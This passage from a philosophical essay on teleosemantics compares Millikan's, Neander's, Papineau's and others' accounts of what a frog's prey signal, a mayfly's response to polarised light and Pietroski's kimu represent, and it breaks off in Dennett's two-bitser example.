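The frog's evolutionary history also rules out the content *a fly or a pellet*. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that there were no pellets where such mechanisms evolved, so the objection could just as well have used "a fly or a flying pig". Even if there had been pellets, catching them would not have fed any frogs, so they would still not be part of the content.

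But *small, dark, moving thing* names one set of properties, which the pellet happens to have, rather than a list of causes with a stray one added. Unlike the humming, these properties also contributed to the frog's success, since it would not have caught its food without responding to them.

### An antelope's blood and a frog's dinner

Neander illustrated this difficulty in 1995 with an example about an antelope, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A gene changes the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its uptake of oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food makes it more resistant to disease, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so it is more likely to survive and breed. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, unlike a by-product such as the thump of a heart.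 There was therefore selection for all of them, and the function of the altered haemoglobin seems to be the whole series.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, sets out a similar series for a slightly idealised frog:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. The speck casts an image on the retina.
3. The nervous system responds with a state that varies with the speck's position and speed.
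4. This state makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog swallows it.
7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
8. The frog digests the insect, which makes it likelier to survive and breed, and so helps the mechanism to persist.

The small dark speck appears at the beginning of the causal series and the food near the end. Ancestral frogs got fed *by* responding to specks, so both properties explain why frogs have the mechanism today. Sober's distinction rules out properties that had no causal role, but it can't be used to choose between two that did.

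This problem doesn't depend on Fodor's simplifying assumption. In a real pond, some dark specks are bits of dirt and some flies sit still, so flies and specks are not quite the same things. An opponent could use that difference against Fodor but not against Neander, because both belong to the series of causes as long as detecting specks led to food often enough.

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, gives a mathematical version of the point. Take any property F that a mechanism might detect. The mechanism can be on or off, and F can be present or absent, which makes four kinds of occasion. Let w be the average effect on the animal's fitness of each kind. The mechanism's fitness contribution, described as a detector of F, is

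FC(F) = P(F) × [w(on | F) P(on | F) + w(off | F) P(off | F)] + P(not F) × [w(on | not F) P(on | not F) + w(off | not F) P(off | not F)].

This is the average benefit of having the mechanism, calculated separately for when F was present and when it was absent. As an invented example, suppose a frog has a thousand opportunities to snap.

| What is there | Occasions | What the frog does | Value of each | As a fly detector | As a speck detector |
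|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly, moving | 90 | snaps | +10 | hit | hit |
| A drifting bit of dirt | 10 | snaps | −1 | false alarm | hit |
| Neither | 900 | nothing | 0 | correct rejection | correct rejection |

If we describe the mechanism as a fly detector, it has 90 hits worth 10 each and 10 false alarms worth −1 each, for a total of 890, or 0.89 per occasion. If we describe it as a speck detector, it has 100 hits worth 8.9 each on average and no false alarms, so the total is again 890. The frog's behavior and its results are the same under both descriptions, and the only difference is whether ten of the snaps count as false alarms or hits. Martínez proves that the equality holds in a model of the same kind, even when the two properties don't match perfectly.

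The two descriptions divide the total benefit differently. A speck detector is correct every time it fires and a fly detector only nine times in ten, but correctly detecting a fly benefits the frog more than correctly detecting a speck. Neander in effect prefers the description that makes the state more reliable, while Millikan prefers the one that makes a correct state more useful. Either preference needs a separate argument, because the total benefit that drove selection is the same under both descriptions.

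### Properties that can never come apart

In 1996, Fodor returned to his first argument with properties that *must* occur together. Every triangle, for example, must have three sides as well as three angles. He also assumed that, by a law of nature, every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. We can think about hearts without thinking about kidneys, but he argued that no history of selection could favour a response to one and not the other.

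Defenders of teleosemantics answer that the two properties in such a pair either have the same causal powers or they don't. Hearts and kidneys have different ones. A predator might find its prey by the sound of a heartbeat, and its ears would then respond to these creatures because they had hearts, even though they all had kidneys too. There could be selection for that response but not for a response to kidneys, because the predator never responded to kidneys.

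The geometrical pair is harder. If being triangular and being trilateral have the same causal powers, some theories of properties count them as one property, so a thought about either is about the same thing. The thoughts must then differ in some other way, for example in the simpler concepts that make them up, since one involves angles and the other sides. This answer is reasonable for a theory that only tries to explain what thoughts refer to, but anyone who rejects the underlying view of properties will not accept it. Fodor later extended his attack to the idea of "selection for", which put him in conflict with much of evolutionary biology as well as with teleosemantics.

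A pellet is small, dark and moving, but it isn't nutritious. Being nutritious has different causal powers from being small, dark and moving, and the frog's case is difficult because both sets of powers contributed to the frog's success.

### Keeping a single content

If both properties were causes, perhaps the frog represents both. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that its state represents *small, dark, moving food*, which is meant to include every property responsible for the selection. The pellet isn't food, so on this proposal the frog is wrong.

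But many other properties were also responsible. The insects that fed ancestral frogs were digestible, close enough to reach and not poisonous. If the content includes all of these, a single signal in a frog's brain represents a long list of conditions, most of which the frog can't check. Artiga objects that neither common sense nor any scientist attributes contents like that. A theory must do more than give a single answer. As Neander remarked, a theory on which every mental state means *today is Tuesday* would do that too. Agar's content is far less strange, and some philosophers may accept it, but anyone who keeps the list short needs a reason for leaving out the other properties.

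Martínez describes a creature, Democritus, with an innate mechanism that makes him grab and eat anything orange and round. Most such things around him are peaches, which are good for him. Selection could favour this mechanism only because the property it detects (being orange and round) kept occurring together with the property that benefits him (being nutritious). Martínez thinks the content should come from whatever kept these two properties together.

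He relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that regularly occur together because some underlying process maintains the connection. For Democritus, that process is the reproduction of peaches, which also maintains many other properties, such as a certain kind of DNA. The content is the whole cluster, *peach*, so if somebody shows Democritus an orange piece of cardboard, he misrepresents it as a peach. For a frog that ate only one kind of fly, the process would be the reproduction of those flies, the content would be *fly*, and the frog would be wrong about the pellet.

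More than one process may keep a set of properties together. If the whole Earth were a self-regulating system, it would keep peaches together with a core of iron and nickel, and Democritus would represent something enormous. Martínez therefore chooses the process that brings in the fewest additional properties. He admits that the theory of kinds needs further work, for example to distinguish the process by which an animal reproduces from the fertile soil and breathable air that make reproduction possible.

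Artiga raises two objections. First, some states represent things like redness, and redness may not consist in a cluster of properties. Martínez must then either defend an unusual view of what redness is or allow that such states get their content in another way. He can take the second option because he offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, but his solution is then less general. Second, the pattern of light on the retina also regularly accompanies a peach and helps to explain the mechanism's success, and nothing in Martínez's recipe clearly excludes this pattern from the cluster.

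Artiga's own proposal borrows its first step from Millikan. He collects the properties that explain how the systems *using* the signal succeeded in the past, which rules out light patterns. He then picks the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, has wings and is nutritious. None of those properties explains the rest. Being small, for example, doesn't explain why something is nutritious. So the signal represents a fly. Artiga compares this with cystic fibrosis, which explains both a patient's inflamed lungs and his infertility, though neither symptom explains the other or the disease.

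Artiga's proposal doesn't require natural kinds. If only one property explains past success, as may be true of redness, the second stage isn't needed. The proposal also gives a sensible result for honeybees that collect water to cool the hive. Being H₂O explains why water is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive, and biologists do describe the bees as collecting water.

Artiga's theory requires explanation to be an objective relation between properties, so that one property explains others better than its rivals do, whatever anyone's interests are. It also gives up some determinacy when an animal has a varied diet. Dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain why there are aphids, so no single kind of insect qualifies as the content, and Artiga accepts that the content is *a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper*, and so on. "Bug"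 is then roughly the right translation. Frogs also have varied diets, so their signal probably has a similar content. This "or" statement is much less damaging than the one the crude causal theory produced, because it includes only things that fed the animal and so still excludes the pellet.

Artiga argues that the content *fly* also explains behaviour, because toads that snap at pellets and bits of cardboard do so by falsely representing a fly. But the rival content explains the same snaps at least as directly, since a toad that represents a small, dark, moving thing will snap at anything that fits that description. The rival content doesn't explain why snapping is sensible for a toad. So the appeal to behaviour favours *fly* only if explaining behaviour includes showing why it makes sense, and people who disagree about the frog tend to disagree about that too.

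### Accepting that the content is unsettled

All three proposals assume that the frog's state has one correct content. Papineau doubts this, but he first gives a reason to favour *fly*. Functions are effects, and a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, so the signal's function is to help it catch flies. But a frog also gains nothing by catching a fly that it fails to swallow, or by swallowing one that it fails to digest. By the same reasoning, the signal could represent a *stomach-filler*, a *nutrient source* or even a *reproduction enhancer*. Papineau calls this series of effects a "concertina" of functions.

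He considers Neander's way of stopping the series. If my muscles are short of oxygen, my heart may be at fault and my lungs fine. But if my lungs don't get oxygen into my blood, they are malfunctioning. We can therefore pick out the effect a part is directly responsible for. For the frog's prey-catching system, this effect is catching flies, because if a fly is caught but never digested, the stomach may be at fault.

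Papineau thinks that this only moves the problem. The signal belongs to the prey-catching system, but it also belongs to a larger system that gets prey into the stomach, and to a still larger one that digests it. Each has its own direct responsibility, and nothing makes one of them *the* system that the signal informs. On his view, the signal represents a fly relative to the first, a stomach-filler relative to the second and a nutrient source relative to the third. Taken literally, this could even mean that the signal misrepresents the pellet relative to the first system but not the second, since the pellet isn't a fly but does go into the stomach.

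Papineau contrasts the frog with creatures that have beliefs and desires. If I want ice cream, I want the ice cream itself, not whatever good it may do my descendants. My beliefs then represent the conditions under which my actions will get me what I want. The frog's fly-catching signal, however, always leads to the same behaviour and doesn't serve a range of desires. In 1998, Papineau argued that only desires could give behaviour a definite goal. He later withdrew this claim, which left a choice between denying that states in simpler systems represent anything and accepting that what they represent is relative to a system.

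Both options have problems. If we deny that such states represent, vision scientists can't mean it literally when they call cells in the human visual cortex "edge detectors". If we accept relative contents, it is hard to limit them to frogs. Papineau concedes in a footnote that a belief about a possible sexual partner would become a belief about a possible co-parent if we treated it as part of a larger system for conceiving children. Beliefs keep their definite contents only if we insist that the system of beliefs and desires is the relevant one. Fodor could object that this is another choice we make.

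Bergman argues that the frog's state has several contents at once, including both *small, dark, moving thing* and *fly*. His evidence is that philosophers who agree about the frog's eye, brain and evolution have long disagreed about what its state represents, yet nobody suggests that it represents pellets or distant helicopters. He thinks the best explanation is that we expect content both to make sense of an animal's behaviour, which favours *fly* or *food*, and to match what the animal can tell apart, which favours *small, dark, moving thing*. In a frog, a different condition meets each expectation, and calling only one condition "the content" adds nothing to our knowledge.

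Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a question has no single answer, since people can disagree for decades about questions that have one. But it is stronger evidence here, because further experiments on frogs seem unlikely to settle the question.

Bergman (2024) treats each content as one respect in which a snap can resemble the snaps that fed ancestral frogs. A snap at a fly resembles them in every respect that matters, but a snap at a pellet resembles them in only some. The frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore only partly mistaken, because it is right that there is a speck but wrong that there is an insect. This means that correctness comes in degrees. Most philosophers think that truth does not, so Bergman has to distinguish being correct from being true. He must then explain why we ordinarily call a sentence simply true, without saying which of its contents we mean.

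He has also dropped one of his original arguments. In 2021 he compared the frog's state to vague words such as "bald", which are useful although they have no exact boundary. By 2024 he thought the two were probably different. It is unclear whether any exact height, such as 180 centimetres, is the boundary for "tall", whereas the frog's state has several candidate contents that each clearly meet the conditions for being a content.

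Like Papineau, Bergman wants human beliefs to keep definite contents, and he uses an imaginary frog to explain how they might. The frog learns that small dark things are unpleasant to swallow when they follow the "pop" of an air gun, and it stops responding to them. If the frog's state represented small, dark, moving things, learning would have made the frog worse at representing them, which is odd, since it has become better at finding food. It seems more natural to say that the state represented flies, or food, all along. The argument resembles Dretske's about the poisonous plant, and Bergman acknowledges in a footnote that it is open to the same reply, that the content changes with learning.

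The second step in the frog's series, the image on its retina, is a further problem for Bergman. The image helped ancestral frogs catch food just as the speck did, so on his basic theory it is one of the state's contents. But hardly anyone believes that a frog represents images on its own retina. Bergman could accept that it does, or he could add a rule that excludes the image, but adding a rule would mean looking for the kind of principle he had hoped to do without. He leaves this choice open.

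## Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt

Mayflies grow up under water. The winged adults live briefly, mate in swarms on late spring evenings, and lay their eggs in the stream or lake they came from. Near some streams, however, females lay their eggs on the road. Each packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of those laid on asphalt survive. Roads attract whole swarms of healthy mayflies without anyone intending it, whereas an experimenter had to shoot the pellet past the frog.

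Entomologists used to explain this in two ways. Some thought that the males gathered over roads because they used them as landmarks. That could explain the swarming but not the eggs, because mayflies normally lay only on water. Others thought that wet roads attracted mayflies because they shone like water, but mayflies lay on dry roads too.

### Black plastic on a dry road

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, looked for the cue on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. On evenings in May and June, they laid one-by-two-metre sheets of material on the asphalt and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in half a minute. They used only black, white and silver materials to exclude colour as a factor, and randomised the order of the sheets. On one evening, 14 counts of the species *Rhithrogena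 semicolorata* totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. On another evening, a larger species landed 117 times on the black plastic, twice on the white and never on the foil.

The researchers also measured the light that each surface reflected. Direct sunlight vibrates in every direction across its path, but light that glances off a smooth, level surface such as a pond vibrates mostly horizontally. Such light is horizontally *polarised*, and many water insects use it to find water. The degree of polarisation runs from zero, when no direction dominates, to 100 per cent, when all the light vibrates in one direction.

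| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | What the mayflies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | swarmed, mated and laid eggs |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | the same, but preferred black plastic |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | landed in small numbers |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | hardly ever landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | hardly ever landed |
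| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | hardly ever landed |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | hardly ever landed |

Only the degree of polarisation increased with the mayflies' interest in the sheets. Brightness can't explain the results, since the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. Shininess can't explain them either, since the foil and the white plastic were shiny. The sheets were all equally warm, and the two plastics were the same material, so they probably smelled the same.

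Other trials supported this explanation. When the researchers lifted the black sheet and moved it slowly while keeping it level, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that it would reflect vertically polarised light, the mayflies ignored it. The researchers also netted mayflies over the black plastic. Those they released over another material flew back, while those they released over a second black sheet carried on mating and laying eggs. None of these comparisons changed only the polarisation. Turning the sheet upright came closest, but it also removed the level surface beneath the swarm.

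After the evening's swarming, the mayflies landed to roost on all the test surfaces alike. The polarised light therefore seems to guide mating and egg-laying, but not landing in general.

A dry road can attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does. Ripples scatter the light from running water, and some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarised, which partly cancels the horizontal polarisation of the reflection. Asphalt has no ripples and absorbs the light that enters it. Kriska and colleagues suggest that asphalt can be a *supernormal stimulus*, one that triggers a stronger response than the natural object does.

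The target here is water, and the cue is strong, horizontally polarised light. Road-building separated them, while the insects' eyes stayed as they were.

### Evolutionary traps

Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*. An animal responds to a cue in a way that served its ancestors well, but its surroundings have changed quickly and the response now harms it. If the animal is choosing a place to live or breed, the usual term is *ecological trap*.

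The crude-oil lakes in the Kuwaiti desert were another trap of this kind. As Kriska and colleagues recount, oil reflects strongly polarised light, and dragonflies of both sexes came down to touch the surface or lay eggs and died in it. Natural tar pits, such as those at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, probably caught water insects in the same way during the Pleistocene, so a trap doesn't require human activity. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* describes mayflies that fly upriver along the polarised reflection of the moon. The lamps on the bridge give out unpolarised light, but after reflecting off asphalt or car paint it resembles the light from the river, and the females lay their eggs on the roadway.

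A female that lays on a road loses her eggs, so selection could favour females that are better at telling roads from water, but only if this ability is heritable and they can use some cue other than polarisation. The Hungarian roads provide little evidence of whether mayflies are adapting. Kriska and colleagues had seen mayflies on them every year for a decade, which is only about ten generations for an insect that breeds once a year. The researchers did not compare numbers between years, so they could have missed a gradual decline.

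### Millikan: what the user of the signal needed

Suppose that polarised light puts a mayfly's brain into a state that sets off egg-laying, and call this state M. Its existence is inferred from behaviour. In 1998 biologists knew the anatomy of mayflies' eyes but nothing else about how the insects see polarised light. Whether M is false when a female lays on a road depends on what M represents.

According to Ruth Millikan, a representation always stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. Sometimes they are separate animals. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hear the splash and dive. In other cases they are parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the motor system that makes the frog snap.

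Her theory finds the content of a signal in four steps.

1. Identify the consumer's function. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of supplying food.
2. Take the past occasions on which consumers of this type performed that function and so helped the type to persist.
3. Ask how the consumers succeeded on those occasions, and which condition in the world had to accompany the signal for them to succeed in that way. Millikan calls this a *Normal* condition, with a capital N, because it needn't be usual.
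4. That condition is the signal's content.

For the frog, the condition is the presence of food. Ancestral frogs also snapped at specks of dirt, but those snaps did nothing to preserve the mechanism. Millikan therefore concludes that the signal represents *frog food*, and that a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

These steps don't require the signal to be reliable. Papineau, who holds a similar view, imagines in *Teleosemantics* (2016) vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle alarms. The alarm makes other monkeys look up, which helps them only if there is an eagle, so it still means *eagle*. He compares the alarm to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although nearly all of them fail. Dretske's doorbell no longer indicates that someone is at the door once squirrels start to ring doorbells, but on Millikan's theory a signal can keep its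 content despite any number of false alarms, provided that the true ones did enough good in the past.

The way consumers depend on a signal can also give it more detailed content. A honeybee that has found nectar dances, and the direction and distance that the watching bees fly depend on the dance. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses invented figures in which bees fly 300 metres after one waggle, 150 after two and 100 after three. Two waggles then mean that there is nectar 150 metres away. If bees had instead evolved to fly 300 metres after two waggles, and dancers had performed that dance often enough when nectar was 300 metres away, it would have meant 300 metres. A dance that no bee has performed before can also have content, because the rule that connects a dance's angle with the nectar's direction covers it.

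Millikan calls such a rule a mapping, and sometimes writes as if the mapping were the basis of representation. Shea objects that any two sets with the same number of members can be mapped onto each other in many ways. The relevant mapping is the one bees followed when they found nectar in the past, so the consumers' success still fixes the content.

The mayfly is not one of Millikan's own examples, but her theory can be applied to it. The consumer of M is whatever controls the female's egg-laying flight and her drop to the surface. Its function is to get eggs into water. It succeeded in ancestral mayflies when there was water below, so M represents *water here*, and on the road M is false. It would still be false there even if most of the mayflies in a district now laid their eggs on roads.

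The mayfly also raises a difficulty because M seems to have more than one consumer. Polarised light draws males to swarm and mate, and females to lay eggs. Mating over a road succeeds, and may even last longer because the air is warmer. If we consider only the mating mechanisms, the condition for success is something like *mates gather here*, which is true above the asphalt. M would represent *water* for both consumers only if we counted getting eggs into water as part of the mating system's function.

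It is also unclear whether the theory excludes the nearer links in the causal chain. Light doesn't feed a frog, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the image on the frog's retina was also needed whenever snapping succeeded. Oxygen and gravity were needed too, but Millikan's defenders exclude them by counting only conditions that are specific to the occasions when the signal occurs. This doesn't exclude the retinal image, which comes and goes with the signal.

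### Neander: what the eye was selected to respond to

Karen Neander bases what a perceptual state represents on the functions of the system that produces it. Roughly, the state represents whatever is supposed to cause it. She says that a system *responds* to something when that thing causes it to do something else. For example, a visual system responds to red if something red in view causes it to go into a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly for doing this, then responding to red is one of its functions, and the state represents red.

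Neander also needs a rule to exclude nearer links in the causal chain, such as the light that enters the eye. Leaving aside a further condition about similarity, and with the wording slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a perceptual state R in a system S has the content *C is present*, and not *P is present*, where P is a link nearer to the system, if

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C, and
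2. if selection favoured S for producing R in response to P as well, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second clause relies on an asymmetry. A frog's eye responds to moving patterns of light as a means of responding to moving objects, not the other way around, so the signal is about the object.

The first clause limits what the signal can represent about the object. Since frogs can't see whether something is edible, selection can't have favoured them for responding to food value, and food value isn't part of the content. The response spread because small dark things were often edible, but Neander treats this as a background fact about the frog's evolution. She concludes that the signal represents *something small, dark and moving*, and that a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly.

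She defends this verdict by its usefulness to the science of vision. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes the toad's version of the circuit. T5.2 cells in the toad's brain fire at worm-shaped objects moving lengthwise. One group of cells excites them and another inhibits them, and the balance determines which shapes make them fire. They fire at edible worms, but also at a distasteful red earthworm that isn't toad prey. An explanation of how the circuit tells images apart should therefore refer to worm-shaped objects rather than prey.

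Applying Neander's theory to the mayfly takes more care, because polarised light is itself a link between the stream and the eye. By the second clause, M should be about the surface that reflects the light, but this leaves open what M represents that surface as. The mayfly's eye responds to level surfaces that strongly polarise light, whether or not they are wet, so the nearest equivalent of *small, dark and moving* is *a surface that reflects horizontally polarised light*. The road is such a surface, and on this reading the female that lays on it has made no perceptual mistake.

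A follower of Neander could still argue that M represents *water*. Being water is part of why a stream polarises light, so water does cause M, whereas a fly's food value doesn't make it look small or dark. An opponent could reply that water causes M only through its reflecting surface, and that asphalt has a similar surface. But the surface in turn causes M only through the light, and the second clause was supposed to keep such facts from shifting the content to a more proximal cause. Neander applies the first clause before the second, so the outcome depends on whether selection favoured a response to water or only to surfaces like water's. Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. Schulte defends its consistency but thinks it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

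### The kimu and the red flag

In 1992, the philosopher Paul Pietroski tested theories like Millikan's with an invented animal, the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with the mechanism enjoy being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the red sunrise or red flowers. The mechanism spreads only because the climbers escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

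Pietroski thinks it obvious that B represents *red* and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. On Millikan's theory, B represents something like *no snorf here*, since climbing toward red helped ancestral kimu only when it took them away from snorf. Her theory therefore implies that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski suggests a behavioural test. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run eagerly to join them. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them.

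On Neander's theory, Pietroski is right about B. Redness causes B and the absence of snorfs doesn't, so selection can only have favoured a response to redness.

| Case | Content on Millikan's theory | Is the state true? | Content on Neander's theory | Is the state true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog and pellet | frog food | no | something small, dark and moving | yes |
| Mayfly on asphalt | water | no | a surface that reflects horizontally polarised light | yes |
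| Kimu at the flag | no snorf here | no | red | yes |

The road plays the same role for the mayfly as the flag does for the kimu. Yet many people who would say that the kimu are simply drawn to red would also say that the mayfly takes the road for water. Two differences could explain this. Mayflies use water, because their eggs develop in it, whereas kimu never interact with snorf. Water also helps to produce the polarised light, but the absence of snorf doesn't make anything red. So someone could accept the content *water* and reject *no snorf here* by requiring that the thing represented be both a cause of the state and a condition of success. But this requirement wouldn't give the frog's signal the content *food*, for the reason Neander gives.

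Millikan doesn't dispute that the flag test shows what sets off the kimu's behaviour. She replied in 2000 that a state can represent properties other than the ones that cause it. She asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", since it can't see that something is nutritious. Even if tortoises don't think this, her question applies to people too. We have thoughts about water, not just about clear liquid, and a purely causal theory has to explain how thoughts can be about more than what things look like. Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, so some other account would have to explain this.

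Carolyn Price defended Millikan's reading of the kimu in 2001. On her view, we attribute contents to an animal's states to make its behaviour reasonable. Escaping a predator is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red, so we should say that B represents the absence of snorf. Collier illustrates the idea with a person who looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella. We infer that the person expects rain, because taking an umbrella is appropriate only if it may rain. Similarly, it is hard to make sense of a mayfly dropping thousands of eggs unless there is water below.

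The encyclopedia gives several answers to Price. People climb hills to watch the sun rise, and no one thinks they need a better reason. The only reasonable explanation her reading gives for the kimu's dash toward the flag is that they can't correctly represent snorf that are near something red. And perhaps contents don't have to make behaviour reasonable. We expect them to when we explain what a person does, but a scientist studying an animal's vision wants to know how it tells one stimulus from another. Neander and Schulte argue that Millikan's contents are wrong for that purpose. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything deeper, and a kimu that represented only *no snorf here* would have skipped the first stage.

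Papineau replies that Pietroski's readers add something to the story by imagining that kimu have general-purpose colour vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. A state with all those uses would represent *red* on Papineau's theory too, because redness is what the uses would have in common. In the story, though, the state only keeps kimu away from snorf, and Papineau finds it natural to say that it represents *snorf-free*. By the same reasoning, evidence that M guided many unrelated activities in mayflies would favour *polarised light*. But M seems to guide only mating and egg-laying, since the roosting insects ignored polarisation.

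Some water insects that land in the wrong place soon leave, apparently because they detect through another sense that it is unsuitable. A kimu couldn't do this, but a mayfly might. If it did, we would have some reason to say that it had expected water and found none. Kriska and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six species and did not see it. They suggest that polarised light is so strong a cue that it suppresses the signals of the other senses. Their finding doesn't refute the content *water*, but it means we lack the kind of behaviour that would have favoured *water* over *polarised light*.

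### How much a content should include

Catching a fly benefited an ancestral frog only if many other conditions held. An infected fly could make the frog ill, and a nearby crow might kill the frog before it digested anything. Neander therefore objected in 1995 that Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal a content such as *food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on indefinitely. A mayfly's state would similarly represent *water that is free of pesticides and won't dry up before the eggs hatch*. A female that laid in a polluted stream would then be misrepresenting the stream, just as one that laid on a road would be misrepresenting the road.

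Millikan answers that the producer limits how specific the content can be. The frog's visual system could have the function of signalling uninfected food only if it were sensitive to something, such as a pattern of light, that carried the information that the food was uninfected. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information, so the content is just *food*. By the same reasoning, the content in the mayfly's case is *water*, because polarised light used to carry the information that water was present but never that it was clean.

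This reply makes Millikan's theory depend partly on what the producer can detect, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether that departs from her original view. She rejects the label "consumer theory", and her later work says more about producers. The reply also needs a definition of information under which a dark speck can carry the information that there is food but not that there is healthy food. A definition that only requires the speck to make food more likely is too weak, because if most flies are healthy, the speck also makes healthy food more likely, by almost as much.

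Papineau limits the content in another way. He no longer holds that what the frog's signal represents is relative to a system. The system that gets prey into the stomach has a part that catches and a part that swallows, and we can distinguish these parts without mentioning the signal. We need to mention the signal only when we divide the catching part itself. So the signal belongs to the catching system, whose specific job is to catch insects, and it represents a flying insect. In the mayfly, M would belong to the system that places the eggs, and that system would still have done its job if pesticides killed the nymphs a month later.

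Neander's theory doesn't face this difficulty, since the frog's eye is sensitive to neither infections nor food value. The objection to her theory is that it leaves too little room for error. She replies that error is still possible, since the frog's signal is false when something large and looming sets it off, and so is the state that makes a brain-damaged frog snap at a hand. People's states can also misrepresent a grey patch as red when a contrast illusion makes it look reddish.

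All but the last of those errors happen when the system responds to a stimulus it isn't supposed to respond to, usually because something in the animal has broken down. In an evolutionary trap, the animal is intact and gets the stimulus it is built to respond to. Papineau says Neander wrongly assumes that traits in a healthy animal cannot malfunction "simply because the environment is unhelpful". Healthy lungs fail under water, and he sees no reason why a signal shouldn't fail the same way when a speck of mud flies past.

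Neander has a fair answer to part of this. She can agree that the lungs fail to do everything they are for, and that the mayfly's egg-laying fails too, because she claims only that the eye does its own part correctly when it responds to a certain kind of surface. On her account, the fault lies in the connection between polarised light and water, which no longer holds on the road. This describes the trap accurately and would help someone prevent it, for example by making roads rougher and paler. But it also implies that none of the mayfly's perceptual states is false, even when its eggs die.

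Even the few landings on the matt cloth aren't examples of error, because most of the *Rhithrogena* mayflies that came down there were pairs that had begun to mate in the air and dropped onto it by accident. Mayflies also sometimes responded to the slightly shiny cloth, whose light was only 15 per cent polarised. Whether those responses were errors on Neander's theory depends on how strongly polarised light must be to count as what the eye was selected to respond to. The experiments suggest that mayflies stop responding when polarisation falls to somewhere between 9 and 15 per cent, but this shows how their eyes work now, not what they were selected to respond to.

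Another objection is to Neander's requirement that a state be caused by what it represents. According to the encyclopedia, Ganson argues that we judge distance partly by visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. If so, on Neander's theory the resulting states don't represent distance. Collier would replace causation with covariation, so that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. On this version, the toad's T5.2 cells represent both *worm-shaped* and *prey*. Collier accepts both contents because they explain different things. *Worm-shaped* helps explain how the circuit sorts images, while *prey* helps explain why the toad has a circuit with those sensitivities and why snapping is appropriate.

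By the same reasoning, M would represent both polarised light and water, and on the road it would be right about the light and wrong about the water. But M also varies with open sky, because a stream under an open sky reflects more polarised light than one in deep shade. Mayflies mate only where the sky is open, because the males usually spot the females from below. Varying with open sky was therefore also useful to ancestral mayflies, and it helps to explain why swarming over a bright stretch of water is appropriate. If that is enough to make *open sky* part of the content, M is right about the light and the sky on the road, and wrong about the water.

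## A coin detector moved to Panama

A mayfly on a road responds to polarised light as her ancestors did, and loses her eggs. In other cases, a response keeps working after the surroundings change, because something new has replaced what it used to track. It is then harder to say whether the state behind the response has become false or has come to mean something else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, used the example of a drinks machine to raise this question.

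### Quarters and quarter-balboas

The machine is built to accept US quarters and reject everything else. Dennett calls it a *two-bitser*, since "two bits" is an old name for a quarter. When it accepts a coin, it enters a physical state, Q, which its users take to mean that a genuine US quarter is in the slot.

The mechanism rejects some good quarters, and certain metal slugs put it into state Q as reliably as quarters do. If these slugs became common, engineers could build a more sensitive mechanism, and cheats could then make better slugs. At some point further improvements would cost more than they saved. So the way the mechanism works doesn't show that Q means *quarter* and not *quarter or slug*. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the machine can show this. The target is quarters, and the cue is a combination of weight, thickness,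 diameter and material.

Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas are legal tender. They have a different design from US quarters, but a coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines can't distinguish the two if the balboa dates from between 1966 and 1984. American mints struck these balboas from the same metal stock. The machine therefore sells drinks in Panama just as it did at home, and the same objects put it into the same physical state. But different acceptances now count as errors. In the United States a quarter-balboa was a kind of slug, and in Panama a US quarter is. (The example assumes that the Panamanian owner wants only balboas.)

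### How long a record it takes

Suppose the machine accepted quarters for ten years before the move. When the first balboa goes in, the machine might be correctly detecting a balboa, or it might be making what Dennett calls a "force-of-habit error" and taking the balboa for a quarter. He asks how long it must work in Panama before it stops being a quarter detector.

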